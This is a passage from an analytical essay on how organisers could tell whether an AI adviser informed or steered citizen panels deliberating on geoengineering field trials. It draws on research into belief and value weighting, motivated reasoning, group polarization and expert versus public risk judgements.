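The calculation uses panel averages, which is accurate only if beliefs and weights are uncorrelated across members. Suppose half of a panel has a benefit weight of 0.8 and a believed benefit of 80, and the other half has 0.2 and 20. The averages are 0.5 and 50, which multiply to 25. But the individual members' products are 64 and 4, which average 34. People who care most about a benefit may well also expect it most, so an organiser should apply the rule to each person before averaging.

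### Measuring a weight

An organiser could ask members how much each consideration matters to them, but members may not know. The organiser could instead infer the weights from a series of judgements, as Hammond did in earlier work. In one study that Dhami and Mumpower describe, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their answers to a Rorschach inkblot test. A regression for each clinician showed the weight that clinician gave to four features of the answers. Models fitted to half the patients predicted the clinicians' judgements of the other half well, with a median correlation of 0.85.

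For the geoengineering panels, the organiser could describe 30 imaginary trials, each with a stated benefit and risk, and ask every member to rate them all. Because members would all be given the same facts, differences between their ratings should mostly reflect how much weight they give to benefit and risk. Collecting ratings before and after the event would also show whether those weights changed or the lottery had put people with different weights on the AI-assisted and unassisted panels.

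The benefit and the risk have to vary independently across the imaginary trials. In Denver, the experts' ratings of injury and of harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so nobody could have told which of the two a person cared about from their choice among the real bullets. The weights are also valid only if people add considerations up, and Hammond later admitted to having overemphasised regression as a model of how people combine them. A member who would reject any trial above a certain level of risk, whatever its benefit, has no fixed risk weight to measure.

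### Are changed beliefs innocent and changed weights suspect?

The 10 points from beliefs cannot reliably be counted as learning, nor the 2.5 points from weights as manipulation, even though an adviser is supposed to inform people and nobody asked it to change their values.

Changed beliefs can be false or one-sided. In the earlier example of the ten worries, half of the adviser's effect was steering even though all its reports were accurate. All 10 points here could likewise come from information, steering, or a rumour that spread only among the unassisted panels. This doesn't conflict with the earlier estimate that the assisted panels' better quiz scores explain only about 3.4 points, because the 10 points cover everything members believe about the trial's benefit and risk, including false beliefs and matters the quiz left out.

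Factual claims can also contain value judgements. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) points out that demonstrating the absence of an effect is intrinsically difficult, and imagines an opponent of apple juice who argues before a "science court" that five gallons a year are harmful. How much evidence the judges should require before dismissing the claim depends partly on whether it would be worse to ban a harmless drink or permit a harmful one. An adviser that calls the risk of a field trial "negligible" has made a similar value judgement. Members who accept that description will report that they believe the risk is lower, and the analyst will count this as a change in factual belief.

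Members can change their weights for good reasons. A member who has never thought much about people who depend on the monsoon may hear from someone whose family does, and then give more weight to the risk to rainfall. Another may notice that they accept similar risks from other experiments and decide that they judged this one too harshly. Both have learned something about what matters without learning a new fact about the trial.

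Some suspicion of large changes is still reasonable. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) write in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* that moral beliefs are often strongly held, and that earlier research found them to be rooted in emotion and socialisation rather than deliberative reasoning. If that is right, a weekend of argument should not usually transform a panel's values, although their experiments found that one counterexample can lead people to revise a particular moral belief. One check is whether the new weights carry over to other questions. Someone who has come to care more about scientific knowledge should also be more favourable to other risky experiments. If the change applies only to the conclusion the adviser favoured, moral learning is a less likely explanation.

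### When moral views shape factual beliefs

The method works best if people form their beliefs and their values separately, but there is good evidence that they often don't. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied conflicts between an act's consequences and its inherent morality, meaning whether it is right or wrong regardless of what follows. For example, someone could consistently believe that capital punishment deters murder but is still wrong. In both artificial and real-world dilemmas, however, the more people considered an act inherently immoral, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. Liu and Ditto argue that people often resolve a moral conflict by adjusting their factual beliefs to fit their moral judgment.

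A correlation of this kind could also arise if people judge an act immoral because they expect it to do harm. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck therefore tested the direction of causation in a preregistered online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. They found that values influence factual beliefs, and that the effect depends on people's existing political leanings. Financial incentives to distort beliefs had no such effect, which suggests to them that deep values are a stronger motive than money.

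People may not regard this as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence did not support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. A panel member who reasons this way could be open about it and see nothing to correct.

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, use "factualization" to mean constructing factual-sounding justifications for a moral evaluation. An AI adviser could make this much easier. A member who already thinks tampering with the atmosphere is wrong can ask for evidence that trials are dangerous and receive a fluent list within seconds, and a member who thinks the opposite can get evidence that they are safe just as quickly.

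A difference of value can therefore show up as a difference of fact. Suppose many unassisted members object to the trial on principle, because nobody asked the countries that share the atmosphere. The rating rule has no term for consent, so if Liu and Ditto are right, some of that objection will show up as a higher believed risk. Suppose also that the adviser talks the assisted members out of the same objection without telling them anything new about the risk. If their believed risk falls from 50 to 40 as a result, support rises by 5 points, and the analyst will attribute all 5 to beliefs. Half of the apparent effect of beliefs would then be an effect of values.

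The separation still has some use. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that the tendency to conflate moral and practical good makes political conflict worse, because groups with different values come to disagree about facts as well. Asking about facts and values separately at least lets members say that a trial would be safe but wrong. The organiser should add a question about consent, and be suspicious if beliefs about risk change among people who could not name any new evidence.

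### Do the preferences fit the reasons?

An adviser might also change what members want without changing their beliefs or their weights. For example, members might get used to a draft recommendation that the adviser keeps repeating. Their ratings would then no longer match the reasons they give.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, measure this kind of match with a Deliberative Reason Index. Each member of a group sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". These are the considerations, and they include both facts and values. Each member also ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate how strongly the two agree on the considerations and how strongly they agree on the options, both as correlations. If people's preferences follow from their reasons, the two correlations should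 be about equal. The researchers plot them against each other and measure how far each pair lies from the line of equality:

$$d = \frac{|r_{\text{considerations}} - r_{\text{preferences}}|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A pair with correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 is about 0.35 from the line. A pair with −0.3 on both is on the line, because two people who disagree about the reasons ought to disagree about the policy too. The index combines the distances for all pairs. A higher score means the two correlations match more closely, so consensus alone doesn't raise it.

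One of the groups was the Queensland jury that Goodin and Niemeyer studied, which had to decide the future of a road through the Daintree rainforest. At the start, the twelve jurors agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do, and the index was −0.07, about what random answers would produce. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had split people who had much in common. By the end, the jury's index had risen to 0.49. Across the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues examined, the index rose in 16, by an estimated 0.11 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. In a Swedish study, it improved substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey.

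If the index fell in the assisted panels but rose in the unassisted ones, the organiser would have good reason to suspect that the adviser had moved preferences directly. A rise in the assisted panels would be harder to interpret, because Niemeyer and colleagues designed the index to involve no judgement about the content of the conclusions. If every member accepts the same false estimate of the risk and adjusts their preferences accordingly, the score can still be very high. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that a group could conceivably raise its score by unconsciously adopting a framework from experts, but they think this unlikely when members hear diverse perspectives, and they found no sign of it in their forums. Assisted panels that consult the same adviser all weekend are less protected by such diversity.

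Pressure to agree can also raise the index in a group that starts out like the Queensland jury. Two members whose correlation is 0.6 on considerations and 0 on preferences are 0.42 from the line. If an adviser nudges both into the same ranking of the options, their preference correlation becomes 1 and the distance falls to 0.28, so the score improves although neither has reconsidered anything. Niemeyer and colleagues have a partial answer. In the Swedish study, even pairs who still disagreed about both considerations and preferences moved closer to the line, which pressure to agree would not explain. An organiser should look for the same pattern in the assisted panels before treating a higher score as a sign of better reasoning.

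### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The opposite problem arises when people agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this "spurious unanimity" and illustrates it with a bridge. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing one. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and methods to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra traffic and convenience. Both groups favour the bridge, but they have opposite hopes and expectations for the traditional way of life.

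Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. He argues that an observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that a preference alone is not a reason. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons for their preferences. When those reasons conflict, they give the observer no basis for either endorsing or rejecting the shared preference.

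Field trials could easily produce spurious unanimity. Suppose two members both think that full-scale geoengineering has a 50% chance of going ahead if there is no trial. One would value it at +10 and expects a successful trial to raise the chance to 80%. The other would value it at −10 and expects the trial to expose so many problems that the chance falls to 20%. For each of them, permitting the trial is worth

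$$10 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -10 \times (0.2 - 0.5) = 3.$$

They support the trial equally strongly. But if an adviser convinces both that the true figure is 60%, the trial becomes worth +1 to one and −1 to the other, so they now disagree about whether to run it. Any shared estimate other than 50% would divide them. Better information can therefore end a consensus, and an organiser would be wrong to take the new disagreement as evidence that the adviser had polarised the panel.

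Even unanimity about a fact can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, then put it back, without seeing each other's draw. They are asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and so will say that the total is probably odd. If both say this, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong. They would correct themselves as soon as they told each other what they had drawn. Panels in separate rooms could make the same kind of error if each had found a different piece of evidence, and averaging their estimates would not correct it.

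One reply to Mongin is that people can make a democratic decision without agreeing on the reasons for it, and he largely accepts this. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty but does not call it into question. A panel whose members vote for a trial for conflicting reasons may therefore have made a legitimate decision, even though their vote is poor evidence that the trial is a good idea.

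The same thing can happen between the two sets of panels. Suppose the assisted panels had the beliefs in the table, 60 and 40, but had come to care less about the benefit and more about the risk, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Their support would be

$$50 + 0.4 \times 60 - 0.6 \times 40 = 50,$$

exactly the same as that of the unassisted panels. Beliefs would have raised support by 10 points and weights would have lowered it by 10. There would be no gap to explain, even though the two sets of panels disagreed about both the facts and the values.

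## Group polarization and other errors on the unassisted side

The unassisted average of 50 may be wrong because discussion can mislead a panel. One well-studied example is group polarization, in which members push one another further in the direction they already leaned. In theory, it is strongest in *enclave deliberation*, discussion among people who already share a view.

### Why groups become more extreme

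Suppose a panel starts out mildly opposed to field trials. Most members know more arguments against a trial than for one, so they mostly raise objections. A member who arrived with two objections may leave with six, having heard hardly any replies.

The other main mechanism is comparison with others. A member who felt unusually sceptical at home may find that the rest of the panel is just as sceptical, and take a stronger line to stand out or to show that they belong. Members who favour the trial may notice they are outnumbered and keep quiet, which makes the arguments even more lopsided. An AI adviser could supply the missing arguments, but members would still want to fit in.

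A group can be right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose three members each start with even odds that a trial would be safe, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that makes them 60% sure. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5. Once they share their evidence, the odds are $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 to 1, so all three should be 77% sure. The shift is a mistake when members of a group that already leans one way treat the arguments they heard there as a fair sample of the arguments that exist.

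### Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) found polarization among 63 Colorado citizens. They met in groups and talked about three issues: same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming. Discussion made the groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, more liberal on all three, and it made those from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, more conservative.

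Members of the same group also came to agree more with one another. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call this homogenization and distinguish it from polarization, in which a group's average moves toward the end of the scale it was already closer to. Both happened in the Colorado groups. But the experiment was small, and because each group's members all came from one city, it cannot show how mixed groups would have behaved.

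*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) compared like-minded and mixed groups in Finland. The researchers asked a random sample of adults around Turku 14 questions about immigration, combined the answers into a score from 0 (against) to 14 (in favour), and left out people near the middle. In spring 2012, 207 of the others spent a day in groups of about eight. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a like-minded group or a mixed group with four members from each side. Every group had a factual briefing, a moderator, and rules about respecting other opinions and justifying one's own. A control group of 369 people only answered the surveys.

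| Starting view and group | Before | After | Change | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Against, mixed | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
| In favour, like-minded | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 | +0.80 |
| In favour, mixed | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 | +0.45 |

Judging by the changes in opinion alone, like-minded opponents of immigration became more favourable to it, and like-minded supporters became only slightly more so. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that deliberative rules curb polarization.

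People in the control group, who only answered surveys, drifted about half a point towards the middle from both sides. The researchers suggest that the surveys made them think about the issue. The drift may also be a statistical effect. The researchers had selected people whose answers were far from the middle, and some of those answers were extreme by chance, so the same people would tend to give milder ones the next time. Compared with the control group, like-minded supporters moved 0.80 points further in favour, a moderate polarization.

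All four differences in the last column favour immigration, so the event as a whole seems to have moved people towards one side. Gastil and colleagues found a similar lean in deliberative polls. Better arguments on that side could explain the shift, but so could the format.

The like-minded groups did not reinforce factual errors. Correct answers to questions about immigration rose by 19 percentage points in the like-minded groups and 22 in the mixed ones. The gains came on questions the briefing had covered.

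### America in One Room

Polarization can also fall sharply. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals in groups of about 13. On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at the far end of the scale. By the end, the parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26, and the researchers count 19 of these changes as significant. Opinions in a control group of 844 hardly changed.

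The parties did not usually meet in the middle. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democratic support fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap between the parties shrank by 1.4 points even though the Democrats became more extreme. Support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 8.31 to 6.34 among Democrats and from 3.26 to 2.57 among Republicans. Both cases show that polarization can fall while the average opinion of the whole sample shifts.

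Fishkin and colleagues credit the design of the event. Mixed groups, balanced briefings and moderators who kept their views to themselves evened out the arguments. Participants also gave their final ratings privately and never had to vote by a show of hands, which reduced the pressure to conform. This seems plausible, but every participant experienced all of these features, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered.

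### Which conditions matter

Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 studies of group discussion, from short classroom exercises to citizens' assemblies that lasted several weekends. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 reported that polarization rose and 31 that it fell. The split is less even among studies with a similar design:

| Design | Studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
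|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 11 | 23 |
| No facilitator | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| Facilitator | 46 | 11 | 24 |

Mixed membership and facilitation are both associated with lower polarization, but the table cannot separate their effects. Political scientists tend to run discussions with a facilitator, a briefing and varied members, while social psychologists more often study short discussions among a few people. In political science, 59% of the studies found that polarization fell, compared with 16% in social psychology. Caluwaerts and colleagues add that researchers in each field may be more willing to publish the results they expect. Some studies also count a group as polarized when it moves towards one extreme, while others do so when its members split into opposing camps.

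The review does not compare studies with and without a briefing, and such a comparison would be weak because only 7 of the 80 studies clearly gave participants no information. In Finland, a briefing may have kept opponents of immigration from polarizing, but how much people learned did not predict how their opinions changed. Support for balanced briefing therefore comes more from the theory of lopsided arguments than from direct tests.

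The effect of facilitation also has two possible explanations. A facilitator may make it safe to raise every argument, or may convey which result the researchers hope for. The same doubt would apply to an AI adviser that ran the discussion, since it could steer panels toward more moderate views.

Like-minded groups don't always polarize. In *Deliberation and Polarization: Evidence from Group Decision Experiments*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently moderated their decisions, contrary to what theories of enclave deliberation predict.

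The unassisted geoengineering panels have a moderator, a booklet and members chosen by lottery, so they resemble the Dallas groups more than the Boulder ones. Severe polarization is therefore unlikely, although a lottery will sometimes produce a lopsided panel of twelve.

### One-sided rhetoric and unshared knowledge

Some errors push every panel in the same direction, wherever it starts. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured before discussion. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards. A debate about the atmosphere could also have an asymmetry, if it is easier to call for caution than to defend a small risk. All twelve unassisted panels would then finish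 too low, which would help explain the gap if the adviser protected the assisted panels from the asymmetry.

Panels can also fail to use what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups choose between candidates in a simulated political caucus. In a simplified version of the problem, all three members know the same three points for candidate B and the same one point for candidate A. Each also knows another point for A that the others do not. Every member therefore sees three points for B and two for A, although together they know three for B and four for A.

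The group could discover which candidate was better by talking. But Stasser and Titus argue that discussion tends to be dominated by information that everyone already knows and information that supports the members' existing preferences. When all members had read all the information about the candidates, groups chose the better one 83% of the time. When each member had read only part of it, groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start.

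Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a 10% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all twelve members of a panel comes up with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72,$$

while a fact known to only one member comes up with probability 0.1. This matters because the rarer facts can be the useful ones. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the information they shared, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

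One member of a geoengineering panel might know from working in air-quality monitoring how little material a trial would add to what is already in the air. An AI adviser that questioned members one at a time could bring this out, whereas an unassisted panel might never hear it. The assisted panel would then support the trial more than the unassisted panel did, and it would have a good reason that came from one of its own members.

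### What polarization does to the average

Suppose six of the unassisted panels start with average support of 45 and the other six with 55. Over the weekend, support falls to 41 in the sceptical panels and rises to 59 in the favourable ones. The overall average stays at 50, so polarization contributes nothing to the 14-point gap. However, the standard deviation between panels grows from 5 to 9, which makes the average less precise.

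Lopsided starting views would change this. If nine panels had started at 45 and three at 55, the average would have fallen from 47.5 to

$$\frac{9 \times 41 + 3 \times 59}{12} = 45.5.$$

If all twelve had started at 45, it would have fallen by 4 points. The panels follow the same rule in each case:

$$\text{shift} = 0.8 \times (\text{starting average} - 50).$$

The 50 in this rule is the pivot, the starting view at which a panel does not shift in either direction. It does not have to be the middle of the scale. People who rate a trial at 55 may still have more doubts than hopes, and their discussion may consist mostly of objections. If the pivot were 60, panels that started at an average of 54.4 would finish at 50. Polarization would then have lowered the unassisted average by 4.4 points, and would account for that much of the gap if the adviser had prevented it in the assisted panels.

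### Plotting shifts against starting views

An organiser who surveys members beforehand can look for polarization by plotting each panel's shift (vertical axis) against its starting average (horizontal axis). In the example, the points are (45, −4) and (55, +4), and the line through them has a slope of 0.8.

| Line through the points | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Slopes upwards | Panels moved further in the direction they leaned |
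| Flat, above or below zero | Something moved all panels equally, such as shared facts, steering or one-sided rhetoric |
| Slopes downwards | Panels converged |

Random error in the first survey tilts the line downwards. A panel whose members happened to give unusually high ratings that day will seem to start high and then fall. Suppose the starting averages have a standard deviation of 5, and random error alone would give them a standard deviation of 3. Panels whose opinions had not changed would then produce a slope of $-9/25$, or −0.36, and a true slope of 0.8 would appear as only about 0.15. The organiser should therefore compare the line with one for people who only answered the surveys. Alternatively, the organiser can survey everyone twice before the event, using one survey for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the shift.

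The Finnish results show why the comparison with a control group is necessary. The like-minded groups on each side converged less (a slope of −0.07) than the control group, which had no discussion (−0.17). This again suggests mild polarization, although the −0.07 alone would look like slight convergence.

Goyal and colleagues ran a related regression on discussions at American colleges and universities. Rooms that started one point more favourable to a proposal moved 0.46 points less towards it, which suggests convergence. However, the regression controlled for how supportive each room's statements were, and lopsided statements are one of the main ways polarization would occur. Each extra point of support in the statements was associated with 1.6 points of opinion change, so if rooms that started one point higher had statements only 0.29 points more supportive, the two effects would cancel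 out and the plot would be flat.

Twelve panels give only a rough estimate of the slope. If the shifts scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8 points, the slope has a standard error of about 0.46, and chance would produce a slope as steep as 0.8 about one time in nine. Giving every panel a similar mix of starting opinions reduces noise, but it makes the plot less useful because the starting averages hardly differ. An organiser who suspects polarization might do better to add a few panels deliberately weighted toward one side.

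### Does the adviser also remove legitimate disagreement?

If the plot shows polarization in the unassisted panels and none in the assisted ones, the adviser may have corrected a fault, but it may also have removed disagreement that the panels had good reason to keep. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, reject the usual view that polarization is suspect and moderation desirable. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, people whose opinions became more extreme had similar socioeconomic, cognitive and affective profiles to those whose opinions became more moderate. This is evidence against treating the first group as less capable, though it does not prove that both groups reasoned equally well.

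Discussion can also increase disagreement in mixed groups. In the 2022 deliberative poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, the variance of opinion rose among deliberators on 28 of 71 questions, compared with 2 in the control group. Some deliberators may have discovered that they disagreed about more than they had realised.

Enclaves can have benefits too. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund describe them in *Talking with like-minded people* as protected spaces where people less equipped to face political disagreement may find it easier to take part. An adviser that answered every remark with the opposing case could discourage these people from speaking.

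The plot can help show how much disagreement the adviser removed. Suppose six assisted panels start at 45 and six at 55. An adviser that only prevented polarization would leave the ten-point difference in place, and the line would be flat. If all twelve panels finish at 64, the sceptical ones have risen by 19 points and the favourable ones by 9, so the slope is −1. The adviser has then erased differences that existed before anyone spoke. That could be an improvement if the panels differed only because some members had believed a false rumour. But if the sceptical panels had more members who object on principle to experimenting on a shared atmosphere, better information about the particles would not explain why they finished level with the others.

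## Experts and the public on risk: an earlier case of informed and uninformed judgement

Since the 1970s, researchers have argued about a similar gap between experts and the general public, who often disagree about which hazards are dangerous. The public may have the facts wrong, but it may also care about things the experts leave out, and the experts may have biases of their own.

The disagreement affects how governments spend money. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's worries about the environment with those of its own experts. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts did not think any of these four deserved high concern. They were much more worried about indoor air pollution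 and radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, which the public ranked lowest. The agency's policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking.

### Thirty hazards

The best-known study of the gap is *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked three groups of lay people and a group of 15 experts to rate 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. Each person gave a 10 to the least risky item and rated the others in proportion, so a 200 meant an item was 20 times as risky.

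The League of Women Voters and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The Active Club, a group of business and professional people, ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than all three groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the groups did.

The researchers then looked up how many people each hazard kills in a year, and found estimates for 25 of the 30. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the correlations between these figures and each group's ratings. Squaring a correlation shows how much of the variation in the ratings the death figures account for:

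| Group | Correlation with annual deaths | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 85% |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 | 38% |
| Active Club | 0.56 | 31% |
| Students | 0.50 | 25% |

Everyone also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, including how much people dread them, how familiar they are, and whether people can control them or choose to face them. All four groups gave similar ratings, and all put nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one.

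So the experts and the lay people mostly agreed about these characteristics but gave them different weights. They also seem to have disagreed about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. A government safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. That figure covers only prompt deaths, not cancer deaths years later, which some of the lay estimates may have included.

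### Is the public misinformed?

Sunstein defends what he calls the technocratic view, that regulators should generally follow the science and correct the public's mistakes. He names Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) as another example of this view.

There is good evidence that people make such mistakes. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. According to Sunstein, people overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes, and wrongly thought that homicide kills more people than suicide. He attributes this partly to the availability heuristic. People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a murder is more likely to be in the news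 than a stroke.

Fear can also spread from person to person. Someone who knows little about a hazard may reasonably take a friend's worry as evidence. The next person then hears from two worried people, although only one of them had an independent reason to worry. Sunstein accepts that experts are vulnerable to this too, but thinks their better information makes them more accurate overall.

The public's errors do not by themselves justify following the experts. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* points out that he also has to show that the experts are right. Likewise, even if the unassisted geoengineering panels exaggerated the danger of a field trial, the adviser could have understated it.

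### Does the public count things that experts leave out?

Slovic came to think that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. Two hazards may each kill 100 people a year, but people can reasonably object more to one they cannot avoid, or one that could kill thousands at once. He called this way of judging risk a "rival rationality" and wanted experts to respect it.

Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar argument at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994. He said that Americans know coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors, but fear the reactors more. He thought it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. The EPA has since experimented with including such concerns in its analyses. In one analysis of arsenic regulation, it increased the monetary value of the risk by 7% because people could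 not choose or control their exposure.

Sunstein doubts that dread and lack of control are what make people afraid. The researchers in Slovic's studies supplied these characteristics rather than hearing them from participants, and people might rate a hazard they already feared badly on almost any characteristic. In a longer list of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th, though people choose to use both. Sunstein thinks a simpler explanation is that people believe smoking kills far more people than marijuana does.

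Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, makes the same objection to a list of 19 factors that supposedly affect public concern. The list leaves out expected harm, even though the first thing people usually say about a hazard they fear is that it's dangerous. It is also so long that it can explain almost any fear. Identifiable victims make a risk more worrying, but when the victims can't be identified, uncertainty about the risk can also make it more worrying. Even whether a risk is voluntary is partly a matter of opinion. Driving on the same roads as drunk drivers is hardly more voluntary than eating food with traces of pesticide, but people worry more about the pesticide.

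Margolis also describes a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste that got stuck under an overpass in New York in 1986. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but local news covered the accident intensely because people already feared nuclear waste, and the coverage spread that fear further. Anyone who later concluded that the coverage had caused the fear would have cause and effect partly backwards.

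These objections show that Slovic's correlations cannot establish what causes fear. They don't show that dread is only a by-product, and it would be surprising if people didn't care at all about having a choice. One test would be to give people the true number of deaths and see how much fear remains, but those who stay afraid may not believe the number. Margolis notes that polls show high trust in doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from distinguished panels of them have done little to change public opinion about the most disputed risks.

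### Do both sides reason from their culture?

In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reject Sunstein's account for a different reason. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Sunstein had blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking, and wanted to give more power to expert agencies insulated from politics, whose staff would reason more carefully. His critics replied that people's fears reflect their ideas of a good society. For example, someone who thinks industry has too much power may find it easy to believe that a new chemical is dangerous, while someone who admires free enterprise may find it hard.

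On this account, careful thinking doesn't remove the conflict, because experts have cultural commitments too. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, say that worldviews pervade both popular and expert judgements, and that someone committed to democracy can't dismiss the public's view as a failure of reasoning. If so, values shape what people believe about the facts as well as how much weight they give those facts, much as Liu and Ditto found for moral judgements.

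Experts disagree among themselves. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and the public, but also differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. The differences between employers fit the cultural explanation but don't prove it. Employers may influence what toxicologists think, or toxicologists who are less worried about chemicals may be more willing to work for companies that make them.

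The cultural explanation is less convincing for errors that seem to favour nobody's worldview, such as underestimating deaths from asthma. Its supporters also see a case for Sunstein's proposal, suggesting in *Fear of Democracy* that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from divisive fights over whose vision of society it should endorse. But they would prefer procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews, which is roughly what deliberative panels try to be. One of them, John Gastil, led the study that found a cosmopolitan and egalitarian lean in deliberative polls.

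### How good was the evidence for a gap?

All three explanations assume that experts and the public judge risk differently. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared them and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways known to affect judgements of risk.

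Only *Rating the Risks* had tested whether experts judged the size of risks more accurately than lay people, and it had just 15 experts. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could be an expert on all of its hazards, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. More importantly, *Rating the Risks* asked people to rate "risk" but compared their ratings with annual deaths. Lay people who took "risk" to include dread or unfairness would have looked inaccurate because they were answering a different question.

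Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, therefore asked directly how likely people are to die of various causes. The experts were life insurance underwriters, who assess such risks for a living, and the lay people were students. Both groups put the causes in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the chances of dying from them. The students did as well as the underwriters when both groups estimated each probability directly. The underwriters were better at judging how many times more deadly one cause was than another, but the differences between the groups were small overall.

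Wright and colleagues think this is because underwriters rarely find out whether they were right. A customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, long after anyone could learn from the mistake. Trainees are judged by how closely they agree with senior underwriters, so they would learn any error the seniors share. Weather forecasters, by contrast, find out quickly whether it rained, and their probabilities are very accurate. Experience alone is not enough to make someone good at judging probabilities. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but are no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they have no reason to pay attention.

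Weak evidence for a gap between experts and the public does not show that there is no gap. The underwriters did better on several measures, and students are an unusual sample of the public. The toxicologists also differed a lot from lay people. But it is still unclear how much of the difference comes from what experts know and how much from who they are.

### Giving the public an economics degree

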